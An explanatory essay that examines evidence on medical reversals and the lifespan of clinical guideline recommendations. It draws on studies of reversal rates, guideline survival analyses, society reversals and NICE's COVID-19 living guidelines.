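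Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if there was proof that somebody used it outside a trial. That use could range from occasional to near-universal. Reviewers at *eLife* asked whether this definition was too loose and whether some of the reversed practices had ever been widely used. "This is a fair point," Herrera-Perez and colleagues replied. Measuring how common each practice was would have required searching administrative records for every one, and they left that for later.

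The definition of a reversal can be loose. One published example is vitamin A supplements for newborn babies in Africa, which did not reduce deaths in a trial of nearly 23,000 infants in Ghana. An international expert group had supported the supplements, but the World Health Organization had said there wasn't enough evidence to recommend them. The trial is good evidence about vitamin A, but it is a weaker example of expert advice failing because one of the leading authorities had never given the advice.

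### When a trial finds no benefit

A trial can miss a real benefit, especially a small one. Herrera-Perez and colleagues generally counted a trial as negative if it missed its main goal or failed to show a statistically significant advantage. They labeled a trial "inconclusive" only if it stopped early for certain reasons or its results pointed in different directions, such as longer survival without better functioning. A trial too small to settle the question could therefore count as a reversal.

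One of the trials, a 2006 comparison of insomnia treatments in older adults, was very small, with 16 people taking the sleeping pill zopiclone and 12 taking a placebo. The pill did no better than the placebo on most measures, and the team lists it as a reversal. With so few people, the trial was likely to detect only a very large benefit. The review the team cites alongside it concludes that cognitive behavioural therapy is better than zopiclone, which doesn't settle whether zopiclone is better than a placebo.

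Even a large trial can be inconclusive if the outcome is rare. Another trial on the list enrolled about 161,000 women to test whether yearly mammograms from about age 40 prevent deaths from breast cancer. After nearly eleven years, the death rate from breast cancer was 17% lower among women offered screening. The result was compatible with anything from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase, so it was not statistically significant. The team therefore classed early screening as a reversal, even though the trial's best estimate was that it prevented deaths from breast cancer. There may be other good reasons not to screen at that age. According to a Cochrane review, women are much more likely to be harmed by overdiagnosis than to benefit.

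*Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (van Zwet, Greenland, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) examined the main results of 23,551 randomised trials in Cochrane's database. Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% or 90% power, meaning an 80% or 90% chance of detecting a benefit of a stated size. The paper estimated that the great majority of trials have much less power than that to detect the effects treatments actually have, and that "nonsignificant" results often correspond to important effects.

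Trials that miss real benefits can inflate a count of reversals. Suppose 100 existing practices go to trial and 70 of them work. If each trial has a 70% chance of detecting a real benefit, about 21 of the 70 would fail. Together with the 30 that don't work, a reversal study would report 51 failures, 21 of them mistaken.

Ruchon and colleagues describe a real mistake of this kind. In 2003, a trial of 184 children with sore throats found that the steroid dexamethasone made no important difference to how soon their pain eased. Six years later, a review combining eight trials found that steroids brought relief about six hours sooner on average.

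Low power also helps to explain why doctors adopt useless treatments. When a small trial reaches statistical significance, it has often done so partly by luck, and Van Zwet and colleagues find that such results tend to seriously exaggerate the benefit. A practice adopted because of one of these trials is likely to disappoint in the next one, even if it works a little.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues' main safeguard was to check the reversals against systematic reviews, which confirmed 209 of the 396 (53%). Reviews were inconclusive for 109, and the team found none for the other 78. Counting only confirmed reversals would lower the reversal rate from 24% to about 13% of tests of existing practice. In the oncology study, reviews confirmed only 20 of 64 reversals, mostly because no review existed for the others. The same calculation lowers that study's rate from 13% to 4%.

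Those lower rates are probably too low, because a trial without a review isn't necessarily wrong. Among the 415 original candidates, reviews with clear conclusions confirmed the trial's result in 209 cases and contradicted it in 19, a 92% agreement rate. However, the team accepted a review as confirmation only if it included the trial in question, so the trials and reviews share some of the same evidence.

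The *eLife* reviewers also pressed Herrera-Perez and colleagues on quality. The team answered that they had not formally assessed the reviews but had preferred Cochrane's because of its reputation for careful methods. Cochrane had written 147 of the 209 reviews that confirmed a reversal. The team relied on the reviews to judge the quality of individual trials, which is reasonable for the confirmed cases, but the other 187 rest mostly on a single trial each.

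### From tested practices to all practices

Even a perfect set of trials would only reveal how tested practices perform. Prasad himself has said that "only a fraction of unproven medical practice is reassessed", in an interview quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why doctors still offer treatments that may not help*. The overall failure rate depends on the rest:

overall rate = t × r + (1 − t) × u

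Here t is the share of practices that researchers have tested, r is the failure rate among those, and u is the failure rate among the untested ones. Reversal studies estimate r but not u.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 medical practices, researchers have tested 100 and found that 40 fail. If all 900 untested practices are sound, the overall failure rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If the untested practices fail as often as the tested ones, another 360 fail and the overall rate is 40%. If they fail half as often, it is 22%. The trial results are consistent with all three rates. Testing more practices narrows the range only slowly. If researchers had tested 500 practices and 40% had failed, the overall rate could still be anywhere from 20% to 40%, assuming that the untested practices are no worse than the tested ones.

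Novella's argument suggests that untested practices are usually better than tested ones, since doubt leads to trials. But confidence can also keep a harmful practice from being tested. In the late 1980s, doctors often prescribed flecainide after heart attacks because it suppressed extra heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. A trial published in 1991 found that it did suppress them, but that patients who took it were more likely to die. Bolder, drawing on a book by Prasad and his colleague Adam Cifu, reports that many cardiologists had refused to let their patients join the trial because they were so sure the drug saved lives. If more of them had refused, flecainide might have stayed untested, and everyone would have assumed it was sound. The upper limit in the example is 94%, the overall failure rate if every untested practice is useless. Hardly anyone believes that, but the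 trials alone can't rule it out.

Bolder extrapolates from tested practices to all practices. *BMJ Clinical Evidence* had rated about 3,000 treatments and found that half were of unknown effectiveness. Bolder multiplies that half by the 40% reversal rate to estimate that researchers will eventually reverse 20% of current practice. The calculation assumes that treatments of unknown effectiveness fail as often as those that reach the *New England Journal*, and that none of the others fail. It also assumes that doctors use every treatment equally often, though Novella points out that *Clinical Evidence* warned that its ratings don't measure use. The true share could be 20%, but the calculation gives little reason to prefer that number to 10% or 30%.

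Testing a random sample of established practices would give a better estimate. With a sample of 100, the estimate would usually be within about ten percentage points of the true rate, apart from errors in the trials themselves. But running the trials would be extremely expensive. Herrera-Perez and colleagues spent about 7,000 hours and hundreds of thousands of dollars just reading trials that others had already run. The sample would also include many practices that no one seriously doubts, and doctors may be unwilling to withhold those from half of their patients.

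### Which figure answers which question

A hospital about to join a randomised trial of something it already does could sensibly start by assuming a 24% chance that the practice will fail. That figure comes from the largest count, covers many specialties and excludes cases that a review contradicted. The 40% figure from 2013 comes from a single journal and includes some studies that weren't randomised. The hospital should lower its estimate if good trials already support the practice, and might reasonably raise it if only a plausible theory does.

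The primary-care result is the relevant one for a family doctor who has just read about a well-run trial. About 9% of such findings were reversed over 12 to 17 years, or roughly 0.6% a year if the rate was constant. To estimate how often promising treatments later disappoint, the doctor would divide the 18 reversals in that direction by the number of findings that were initially positive. Ruchon and colleagues don't report how many were positive, but if about half of the 408 were, the rate would also be close to 9%.

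The often-quoted 13% from the 2019 study is the share of randomised trials in the journals that reported a reversal, not the chance that an existing practice will fail.

None of these figures measures the share of all current medical practice that doesn't work. They also don't measure how often published recommendations fail, because some of the reversed practices never appeared in a guideline. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to start with the guidelines and follow each recommendation from one edition to the next.

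## How long medical recommendations last

Researchers have measured how quickly guideline recommendations go out of date in two ways. Some search the medical literature a few years after a guideline appears for new studies that call its advice into question, and they find that about 6% of recommendations go out of date each year. Others compare one edition with the next and record what the committee changed, which gives a rate of about 3% a year. Outright reversals are much rarer.

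### Following 113 recommendations for four years

Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues (2015), in *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, used a random sample of 113 recommendations whose survival the same Spanish team had already measured. The sample came from the 249 recommendations in four national guidelines published in 2008 and 2009, on depression in adults, prostate cancer, childhood obesity and the prevention of further strokes.

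To find out which recommendations were out of date, the team searched the literature again in 2011 and 2012, reusing the original search for three of the guidelines and designing a new one for obesity. The searches returned 39,136 references, of which 668 were randomised trials or systematic reviews relevant to the sampled recommendations. Two clinical experts and a specialist in guideline methods then judged each one. They called a study "key" if it might justify an update, for instance by changing the patients covered, the action recommended, the strength of the recommendation or the quality of the evidence behind it.

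The team found 69 key studies, which affected 25 of the 113 recommendations. They treated a recommendation as out of date from the day its first key study came out. Their Kaplan–Meier survival curve showed 92.0% of recommendations still valid after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four.

If the hazard rate was constant, the four-year figure gives

λ = −ln(0.778) / 4 ≈ 0.063

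or about 6% a year, and a median life of about 11 years. By comparison, *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* reports a median of 739 days for advice on the pandemic. The Spanish team had set out to measure the median directly, but more than three quarters of the recommendations were still valid when the study ended, so the 11 years is an extrapolation from four. It may be too short. Of the recommendations still valid at the start of each year, 8.0% failed in the first year, 6.8% in the second, 5.1% in the third and 4.3% in the fourth. But that decline amounts to roughly nine failures in the first year and four in the last, which could easily be chance.

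The threshold for "out of date" was also low. Two thirds of the key studies changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation, which may make no difference to what a doctor does. Only one of the 25 out-of-date recommendations changed direction. It concerned drug treatment for depression, and nine of the 69 key studies were relevant to it. The team had followed 113 recommendations for a median of 3.6 years, or about 400 recommendation-years, so one change of direction is roughly 0.25% a year. One case is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the rate is clearly far below the 6% a year that went out of date.

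The experts and the methodologist often disagreed about which studies were key. Their agreement scored between 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled their differences by a decision rule and in online meetings, so another panel might well have arrived at a different list. Before the search, the team had also asked clinical experts, most of whom had worked on the guidelines, which recommendations needed updating. The 17 who replied picked 68 of the 249, or 27%, which is fairly close to the 22% found in the full exercise and gives some reassurance about the total.

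The share of recommendations found to be outdated also depends on how thoroughly researchers search. In their follow-up paper, Martínez García and colleagues tried two searches that took less work on the same sample. A narrower search of the main medical database, supplemented by the original searches for questions it couldn't handle, found 22 of the 25 outdated recommendations. A search of a ready-made collection of screened articles from more than 120 journals found only 10, mainly because the collection didn't cover the journals that had published the missing studies. A team that relied on that collection alone would have reported that 9% of the advice was out of date instead of 22%. The full exercise took 43 people about 1,171 hours, which may be why so few researchers have attempted anything similar.

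### How long whole guidelines last

Earlier studies assessed each guideline as a whole. Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, examined 17 guidelines still in circulation from a US government agency. They surveyed members of the original panels and searched for evidence published up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid. The team could not reach a conclusion about the remaining one. Using survival analysis, they estimated that a tenth of the guidelines were outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years (plus or minus about ten months).

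According to the agency's summary of the review, AHRQ (2002), reviewers put a guideline in the "withdraw" category if they doubted even one key recommendation or found evidence that one was missing. This category included the guidelines on depression, heart failure, unstable angina and cataracts. The three guidelines they judged still valid covered the prevention of pressure ulcers, their treatment, and rehabilitation for heart patients.

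The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for the health service in England and Wales. Alderson, Alderson and Tan (2012), in *Survival Analysis of the Life-Span of NICE Clinical Practice Guidelines*, found that about 86% of its clinical guidelines were still up to date three years after publication. The median life was 60 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 51 to 69 months.

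Both sets of guidelines went out of date faster as they got older. After three years, 86% of NICE's guidelines were still up to date, and their median life was five years. At a constant rate, the median would have been nearly 14 years. The figures imply that about 5% of NICE's guidelines went out of date each year for the first three years, then nearly a quarter of the remaining ones each year until the median. The American guidelines followed almost the same pattern, losing about 3% a year up to 3.6 years and nearly a quarter a year after that.

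A guideline may contain a few outdated recommendations before anyone decides the whole document needs replacing, which would make the curve fall slowly at first and then steeply. Review schedules could also have affected the NICE curve, because NICE assessed its guidelines three years after publication and some may have been out of date for a while by then. The American guidelines are harder to explain this way because Shekelle's team re-examined the evidence, but there were only 17 of them, so the shape of their curve is uncertain.

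The two teams drew different conclusions from very similar curves of how fast guidelines become outdated. Shekelle and colleagues recommended checking guidelines every three years. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* explains that they based this interval on the lower confidence limit for the time at which one guideline in ten would be outdated. Alderson and colleagues pointed out that only about 14% of guidelines would need updating at three years, and suggested longer intervals, with some way for outside parties to prompt an earlier review. The teams disagree about how many outdated guidelines to tolerate for the sake of fewer reviews.

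Systematic reviews, on which many guideline panels rely, last about as long. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) examined 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published from 1995 to 2005. It looked for later evidence that changed the statistical significance of an important result, altered the size of an effect by at least half, or raised a new point about benefit or harm that would matter to doctors. For half the reviews, such evidence appeared within 5.5 years. Reviews on heart and circulatory disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

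For 7% of the reviews, the signal had appeared before publication. The share was 23% within two years of publication but only 11% within two years of the end of the literature search, because authors and journals take time to get a review out. The Spanish team measured survival from the literature search, so part of a guideline's survival time has already passed when it is published.

### Why guidelines age faster than recommendations

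A guideline with many recommendations has many chances to go wrong. If each recommendation has a 94% chance of surviving any given year, and they fail independently of one another, the chance that all n of them are still valid after t years is

0.94^(n × t)

For ten recommendations, that is 54% after one year. The median time until at least one has failed is

ln 0.5 / (10 × ln 0.94) ≈ 1.1 years

A single recommendation with the same failure rate has a median life of 11.2 years, ten times the median time to the first failure in a guideline with ten recommendations. Many guidelines contain far more than ten. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Woolf and colleagues, 2012) mentions one on heart failure with 37. At this rate, the median time to its first failure would be less than four months. For the four Spanish guidelines, which averaged 62 recommendations, it would be about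 two months.

In the Spanish sample, 78% of the recommendations were still valid after about four years, but all four guidelines contained some that were outdated: three in the depression guideline, eight in the obesity guideline and seven in each of the other two. The team had sampled fewer than half of the guidelines' recommendations, so the full guidelines may have contained more outdated ones.

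Yet whole guidelines last five or six years in the survival studies, rather than a few months. One reason is that recommendations do not fail independently. A single large trial can upset several at once, and some topics attract far more research than others. A guideline with ten recommendations would last a median of 1.1 years if they failed independently, and 11.2 years, as long as any one of them, if they always failed together. Real guidelines should fall between these limits, depending on how closely their recommendations are linked.

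Reviewers also rarely discard a guideline over a minor failure. Shekelle and colleagues write that a heart-failure guideline with 37 recommendations would clearly need updating if a majority were invalid, and could need it if just one important recommendation was. At 6% a year, 27% of recommendations are stale after five years and 30% after 5.8 years. The median lifespans of whole guidelines are therefore about what one would expect if reviewers judged a guideline out of date once somewhat more than a quarter of its recommendations were stale. None of the reviewers used that rule, but it shows that the studies of individual recommendations and of whole guidelines needn't conflict.

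Another possibility is that a guideline becomes outdated only when one of its key recommendations fails. If a guideline has ten key recommendations that fail independently, and the first failure makes the whole guideline outdated, a median life of 5.8 years means that each one fails at a rate of about 1.2% a year. Key recommendations would then last about five times as long as the average Spanish recommendation. The available studies can't distinguish between these explanations, because none followed both a set of guidelines and the individual recommendations in them.

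A guideline can also go out of date while all its recommendations are still sound, because it omits something doctors now need. *Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) examined nine guidelines that NICE had partly rewritten. The new editions contained 294 recommendations with no predecessor, while committees had replaced only 78 of the old ones after reviewing the evidence. Survival curves for individual recommendations cannot capture this kind of ageing because they track only advice that already exists.

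### What committees change

The original editions of the same nine NICE guidelines contained 1,106 recommendations. Over a median of 7.2 years, committees replaced 78, deleted 124, reviewed and kept 27, and made small amendments to 94 without looking at the evidence again. They did not review the other 783 at all.

The failure rate is 7% if it counts only replacements and 18% if it includes deletions. Among the 229 recommendations that committees replaced, deleted, or reviewed and kept, it is 88%. The 88% is a poor estimate for the rest, because NICE does a partial update when some of the advice needs changing, and committees probably spent most of their effort on that advice. But the 7% is based on the assumption that the 783 recommendations nobody had reviewed were all sound.

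The researchers could find an explanation for only 27% of the amendments, deletions and replacements. Committees had explained 33 of the replacements, attributing 21 to new evidence and 11 to a change in writing style. So a third of the explained replacements may not have changed the advice.

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared American heart guidelines and found that committees kept four in five of the strongest recommendations overall. The share ranged from 94% in one guideline to 15% in another, though the 15% was only two recommendations out of 13.

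The quality of the evidence accounted for some of the variation. Committees kept 90.5% of recommendations based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or observational studies, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. They dropped, downgraded or reversed the rest. After adjustment for differences between guidelines, the odds of such a change were 3.1 times as high for recommendations based on opinion as for those based on several trials, and 3.5 times as high for those based on one trial or observational studies. The margins of error are too wide to tell which of the two weaker groups lasts longer.

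The Spanish sample showed no such pattern. Nearly half of its recommendations were "good practice points", which rest on the panel's clinical experience. Of these 51, 9 went out of date, compared with 16 of the other 62, so the opinion-based advice lasted slightly better, if anything. This is probably because the Spanish team accepted only trials and systematic reviews as grounds for an update. Much of the advice based on experience is never tested in trials, so it was unlikely to be judged outdated. A committee, by contrast, can drop an opinion whenever it changes its mind. In the Spanish sample, recommendations on heavily researched topics were more likely to go out of date: 18 of the 25 outdated ones had more new studies than the median.

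Committees often seem to change recommendations without new evidence. Neuman's study wasn't designed to establish why each recommendation changed, but Penn Today reported that a supplementary analysis rarely traced downgrades to new research. Many may have come from experts reading the existing studies differently. *Efficiency based updating of evidence based surgical guidelines* describes this in a guideline on keyhole surgery, first issued in 2011. When the panel updated its answers to 13 questions, it changed the recommendation for 11 of them. The conclusion from the evidence had changed for only two of those 11. For three, the conclusion was the same but more studies now supported it. For the other six, the panel had mostly become stricter about interpreting the evidence or more experienced with the techniques. The earlier panel had few studies of these new methods, so it had relied on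 its own authority to give surgeons some advice.

Weak evidence may make advice less durable, and the evidence behind heart guidelines has not clearly improved. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* found no clear change between 2013 and 2024 in the share of recommendations with the best grade of evidence. In *Coevolutionary analysis of evidence and recommendations in STEMI clinical practice guidelines*, Borges do Nascimento, Lopes and colleagues examined 2,139 recommendations from 1990 to 2023 on treating a severe type of heart attack. Only 17.7% rested on high-quality evidence. When they matched recommendations in consecutive editions, the grades for strength and evidence had barely changed. This could mean that the advice was good or that nobody had tested it much. Matching also leaves out recommendations that a committee dropped, which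 made up more than half of the losses in Neuman's study.

New research often doesn't change medical advice. The Australian stroke guidelines are living guidelines, which a team updates one recommendation at a time as it continually checks for new evidence. Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?*, looked at 44 of the guidelines' 88 topics. The team had added new studies to 40 of them since 2017, but by the time of publication it had issued new or changed recommendations for only 16. The number of new studies didn't determine whether the advice changed. Five studies on patent foramen ovale, a small hole in the heart, led to a change, while eight on loss of sensation after a stroke did not.

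### How often societies reverse themselves

Counting only reversals produces much lower rates. Gholami and colleagues searched 1,022 guidelines that 20 gastroenterology societies published from 1990 to 2019. They found 129 topics on which a society had issued at least two editions, 292 editions in all. Of these, 163 were revisions of an earlier edition. Ten of the revisions, or about one in 16, reversed earlier advice, with 11 reversals in total.

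The study doesn't report how many recommendations the guidelines contained, so the reversal rate per recommendation is unknown. If they averaged 20 each, 11 reversals would be about 0.4% of the recommendations in 129 guidelines, close to the 0.3% in the American heart guidelines. The true figure could be lower, because at least one of the 11 looks more like a replacement than a reversal. A Japanese guideline stopped recommending that doctors switch patients from the blood thinner warfarin to heparin before some procedures, and instead suggested continuing warfarin or using a newer drug.

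In seven of the 11 cases, the society cited randomised trials as the reason for changing its recommendation. Some of the original recommendations had been based on expert opinion. In 2010, for example, a European society suggested early use of a class of drugs called thiopurines for Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. It advised against this in 2016, after a trial found that the drugs worked no better than a placebo and caused more side effects.

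But randomised trials had supported some of the others. In 2000, the British Society of Gastroenterology recommended isosorbide mononitrate to prevent bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet when patients could not have the usual treatments. The recommendation relied on two trials that had found no significant difference between this drug and a standard one, perhaps only because they were too small. A later trial compared the drug with a placebo and found that it prevented neither bleeding nor deaths, and in 2015 the society recommended against it.

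American liver specialists reversed one recommendation without citing research for either position. In 2005, they suggested threading a catheter into the lung artery of some patients with acute liver failure to check that they had enough fluid. Six years later, they wrote that patients rarely needed the catheter and that it often caused harm. Gholami and colleagues think the specialists were following a change in intensive care, where trials had found little benefit from the procedure.

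The 11 reversals came a median of six years after the earlier edition, a figure that again covers only failures.

In trials published in one leading journal, 40% of the established practices tested failed. Guideline recommendations are reversed far less often. Gholami and colleagues suggest that most gastroenterology recommendations rest on weak evidence that is never tested further. They also suspect that specialist societies are slow to accept evidence against their own practices, and cite a study in which societies' guidelines were more likely than journal editorials to keep recommending a practice after new evidence contradicted it. A low reversal rate can therefore reflect good advice, little testing or a society's reluctance to change its recommendations.

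### Comparing the rates

NICE committees replaced or deleted 18% of their recommendations over 7.2 years, or about 2.8% a year. The 20% that Neuman and colleagues found comes to about 3% a year if the editions were seven years apart on average, which would fit the editions' publication dates. The yearly rate from the Spanish literature search is about twice that.

The lower figure probably misses some outdated advice, since NICE left most of its recommendations unreviewed, but it also includes deletions and rewordings that had nothing to do with the evidence. The higher figure includes many recommendations that needed only a new evidence grade. A reasonable starting point is 6% a year for judging when advice deserves another look, 3% for the chance that a committee will have changed or removed it, and well under 1% for the chance that the committee will have reversed it.

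| Study | Unit | Event counted | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish national guidelines | 113 recommendations | New study that could justify an update | 4 years from the literature search | 22% (about 6% a year) |
| Shekelle and colleagues (2001) | 17 guidelines | Guideline outdated | Evidence up to March 2000 | Half in 5.8 years |
| Alderson and colleagues | NICE guidelines | Guideline no longer up to date | Guidelines published from 2002 | 14% in 3 years, half in 5 years |
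| Shojania and colleagues | 100 systematic reviews | Signal that the review needs updating | Reviews published 1995–2005 | 23% in 2 years, half in 5.5 years |
| Neuman and colleagues | 619 strong heart recommendations | Downgraded, reversed or omitted | First editions 1998–2007, revisions 2006–2013 | 20% (9% without omissions) |
| Martínez García and colleagues | 1,106 NICE recommendations | Replaced or deleted | Median of 7.2 years between editions | 18% (7% without deletions) |
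| Turner and colleagues | 44 stroke topics | New or changed recommendation | 2017–2022 | 36% |
| Gholami and colleagues | 129 gastroenterology topics | Society reverses its own advice | 1990–2019 | 11 reversals |

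## How long recommendations lasted during COVID-19

NICE usually takes one to two years to write a guideline. On 11 March 2020, the health service in England asked it for three on COVID-19 within a week, and NICE published the first ones on 20 March. Paul Chrisp, who ran NICE's guideline centre at the time, told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry that outside organisations had from 9am to 4pm on the same day to comment on a draft, instead of the usual four to six weeks (*Witness Statement of Paul Chrisp*, 2024).

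NICE staff then searched for new evidence every working day until July, and weekly after that. They could change one recommendation without reopening the rest of the guideline. Because these changes were dated, COVID-19 is the best-measured case of experts giving advice while the basic facts were still emerging.

In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, Emma McFarlane and other NICE staff followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 guidelines until 31 August 2022 and found a median life of 739 days, or about two years. The Spanish study of ordinary guidelines implied a median of about 11 years.

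| Recommendations | Number | Median life in days | Updates or withdrawals per 100 recommendations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,182 | 739 | 56 |
| Running services | 620 | 739 | 54 |
| Drug treatments | 205 | 335 | 71 |
| Other treatments | 80 | 775 | 58 |
| Based on expert consensus | 1,074 | 739 | 56 |
| Based on quantitative evidence | 60 | 321 | 79 |

### What ended a recommendation's life

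Each of the 1,182 recommendations is one version of a piece of advice. When NICE updated a recommendation, McFarlane and colleagues counted the old version as ended and the new one as a separate recommendation, so advice that NICE updated twice appears three times. By the end of the study, 954 versions had ended and 228 were still in force.

Of the 954 endings, 163 were minor changes, such as a repaired link or a clearer sentence. The other 791 were "major", a category that included any update for which NICE had done a new evidence review, even if the review left the advice unchanged. It also included withdrawing a recommendation or moving it into another guideline.

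The study could therefore count a recommendation as ended on the day a review confirmed it. It doesn't report how many of the 791 major updates changed what doctors should do, so its figures measure how often NICE revised its advice and can't show how often the advice was wrong.

### Why the curve falls in steps

NICE's recommendations lasted a median of 739 days. The median would have been about 450 days if NICE had ended recommendations at a steady 56 per 100 each year, but it was longer because many ended together on two occasions.

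On 23 March 2021, NICE merged seven of its early guidelines into one and withdrew the originals. Two of the seven dated from 3 April 2020, 354 days before the merger. The median life of all treatment recommendations in the study was also 354 days. The median for advice on diagnosis was 368 days, the same as the time between the first guidelines and the merger.

In May 2022, NICE withdrew a batch of guidelines on protecting patients with other conditions, including kidney disease, lung disease and weakened immune systems, because, it said, doctors now managed the risk of COVID-19 in line with other respiratory infections. NICE had published its guidelines on chronic kidney disease and interstitial lung disease on 15 May 2020, 739 days before 24 May 2022. It had published several others on 9 April and 3 April 2020, 775 and 781 days before that date. NICE's website dates some of the withdrawals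 to 27 May, so these intervals may be a few days off. Even so, the median life of COVID-19 advice seems to reflect mostly the time between the first wave of guidelines and the end of the emergency.

The steps also exaggerate the differences between groups. Recommendations on other treatments had a median life of 775 days, more than twice the 335 days for drug recommendations, but NICE ended drug recommendations only about 22% faster. Slightly more than half of the recommendations on other treatments were still in force after the merger, and almost none of those ended until day 775, when the share still in force fell from over 50% to 25% or less. If a few more had ended in the first year, their median could have been about 354 days.

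### Advice against steroids

Early advice on steroids was badly wrong. Steroids such as dexamethasone suppress the immune system, which might protect the lungs in severe COVID-19 or might help the virus spread. On 13 March 2020, according to *COVID-19 and Sepsis*, the World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend them as a routine treatment.

Nobody had yet tested steroids properly in people with COVID-19. *Current evidence for directed and supportive investigational therapies against COVID-19* traces the WHO's position largely to experience with influenza and MERS, a related coronavirus. A Cochrane review had found more deaths among influenza patients who took steroids, but it pooled low-quality observational studies, in which doctors may have given steroids to the patients who were already sickest. A later influenza study that adjusted for differences between patients found no link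 between steroids and deaths.

The British RECOVERY trial settled the matter by randomly assigning patients to usual care with or without dexamethasone. Among patients who needed oxygen, fewer of those given the drug died within 28 days. According to Chrisp, this result led the health service to start using dexamethasone on 16 June 2020, 95 days after the WHO's guidance.

The WHO then organised an analysis of seven trials with 1,703 critically ill patients. *Immunotherapy Summary for Cytokine Storm in COVID-19* reports that steroids cut deaths within 28 days by 20%. By early September, less than six months after its original guidance, the WHO was recommending steroids for severe and critical cases. According to *Key summary of German national treatment guidance for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, German guideline writers later put the benefit across hospital patients in five trials at 2.8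 percentage points, or about one death prevented for every 36 people treated.

*A systematic review of corticosteroid treatment for noncritically ill patients with COVID-19* notes that the WHO kept its original advice against steroids for people with milder illness, relying on RECOVERY alone. But withholding steroids from the severely ill, as the WHO had previously favoured, probably led to avoidable deaths.

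### A drug that stopped working

In the RECOVERY trial, the antibody treatment casirivimab with imdevimab reduced deaths among hospital patients who had not made their own antibodies. NICE recommended it for these patients on 4 October 2021. Then the Omicron variant spread, and the manufacturer announced that the treatment did not work against it. The health service withdrew hospital access on 24 February 2022, 143 days after NICE's recommendation.

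The trial's findings had been correct for the variants its patients caught. Experts also disagreed about how quickly to drop the treatment. *Care for adults with COVID‐19* (White, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) set out Australia's national advice as of 1 August 2022, which still allowed the treatment for mild Omicron infections if nothing else was suitable or available. The next month, HealthDay (2022) reported that the WHO had replaced its conditional recommendation for using the treatment in non-severe cases with a strong recommendation against it.

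A more careful reading of the evidence in March 2020 might have produced better advice on steroids, but it couldn't have improved the advice on the antibodies, because Omicron did not exist when RECOVERY tested them.

### Why consensus seemed to last longer

In NICE's COVID-19 guidelines, advice based on consensus had more than twice the median life of advice based on quantitative evidence. The American heart guidelines showed the opposite pattern, with recommendations based on opinion about three times as likely to change as those based on several trials.

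Much of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of advice. Of the 60 COVID-19 recommendations with quantitative evidence behind them, 58 were about treatments, while most of the consensus recommendations covered other things, such as how to run a dialysis unit or when to see patients by video. Treatment recommendations lasted a median of 205 days if they had quantitative evidence and 354 days if they were based on consensus, and NICE ended the quantitative ones only about 21% faster. With roughly 28 endings in the quantitative group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

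The rest of the difference may come from what prompted revisions. Heart committees could drop an opinion at will, but during the pandemic NICE mostly revised its guidance when something prompted it to, and its searches found far more to act on for drugs. Chrisp reports that NICE screened 322,789 studies, of which 3,789 related to randomised trials of medicines, and assessed 1,176 of those for their effect on its recommendations. Hardly anyone ran trials of measures such as video appointments in dialysis units, so consensus advice might have lasted because it went untested.

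In the 2025 version of NICE's merged *COVID-19 rapid guideline*, the advice to repeat heart tests daily when doctors strongly suspect heart damage is still dated 23 March 2021. Most of the advice on which patients should get blood thinners, and at what dose, dates from September 2021, when NICE revised it after reviewing the evidence. Both sections have been through the same surveillance process, but the heart advice has not changed in four years. It may still be good advice, and its age alone can't show whether it is.

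Other cases fit the explanation less well. NICE's first critical care guideline, published on 20 March 2020, referred doctors to a frailty scale that takes account of how much help a person needs with daily tasks. Patients and campaigners pointed out that this would make many people with learning disabilities, autism or cerebral palsy look frail when they were not. On 25 March, NICE told doctors not to use the scale for those groups. The advice had lasted five days, and critics had shown what was wrong with it without needing a study.

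Some consensus advice also held up well under heavy testing. The first Australian guideline, on 3 April 2020, made one recommendation about drugs for COVID-19, which was to use them only in clinical trials. By August 2022, the guideline had grown to 77 recommendations for adults, based on more than 170 studies. White and colleagues list 42 treatments that it still restricted to trials and ten that it advised against. The panel recommended no treatment for people with mild illness until August 2021, after it had made 64 recommendations about 57 treatments. The original advice was easy to defend because it committed doctors to so little, but later studies did test it, and it was right about most of the drugs.

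So the lack of testing probably explains part of the durability of consensus advice, though the study can't establish how much.

### New studies, same advice

The Australian stroke guidelines get steady attention from researchers. When Turner and colleagues surveyed the experts who maintain them, nearly all of the 44 topics had new studies, but the guideline team had changed its recommendations on only eight and was revising six more. The advice on the other 30 topics, about two thirds, had not changed. By publication, the number of topics with changed recommendations had risen to 16.

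The team had added 41 studies on spasticity, the muscle stiffness that often follows a stroke, without changing its advice. Topics average more than three recommendations each, so a change to one topic may also have left several of its recommendations unchanged. Turner and colleagues conclude that new evidence more often strengthens old advice than challenges it.

The experts wanted to keep updating the guidelines continually in 86% of their assessments, but thought monthly searches for new evidence were necessary in only 5%. They chose yearly searches most often, in 30%. Some complained that adding every small trial took a lot of work and rarely changed a recommendation.

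Stroke medicine had decades of research behind it by 2017, whereas COVID-19 had none in March 2020. The stroke result is therefore a reason to expect that much untested advice in a mature field would pass if tested, but a weaker reason to expect the same of advice on something new.

### Rarely revised and rarely wrong

How often evidence forces a revision depends on three things:

revision rate = s × f × a

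Here s is the number of serious tests a recommendation faces each year, f is the chance that a test contradicts it, and a is the chance that the publisher then acts. Only f reflects the quality of the advice.

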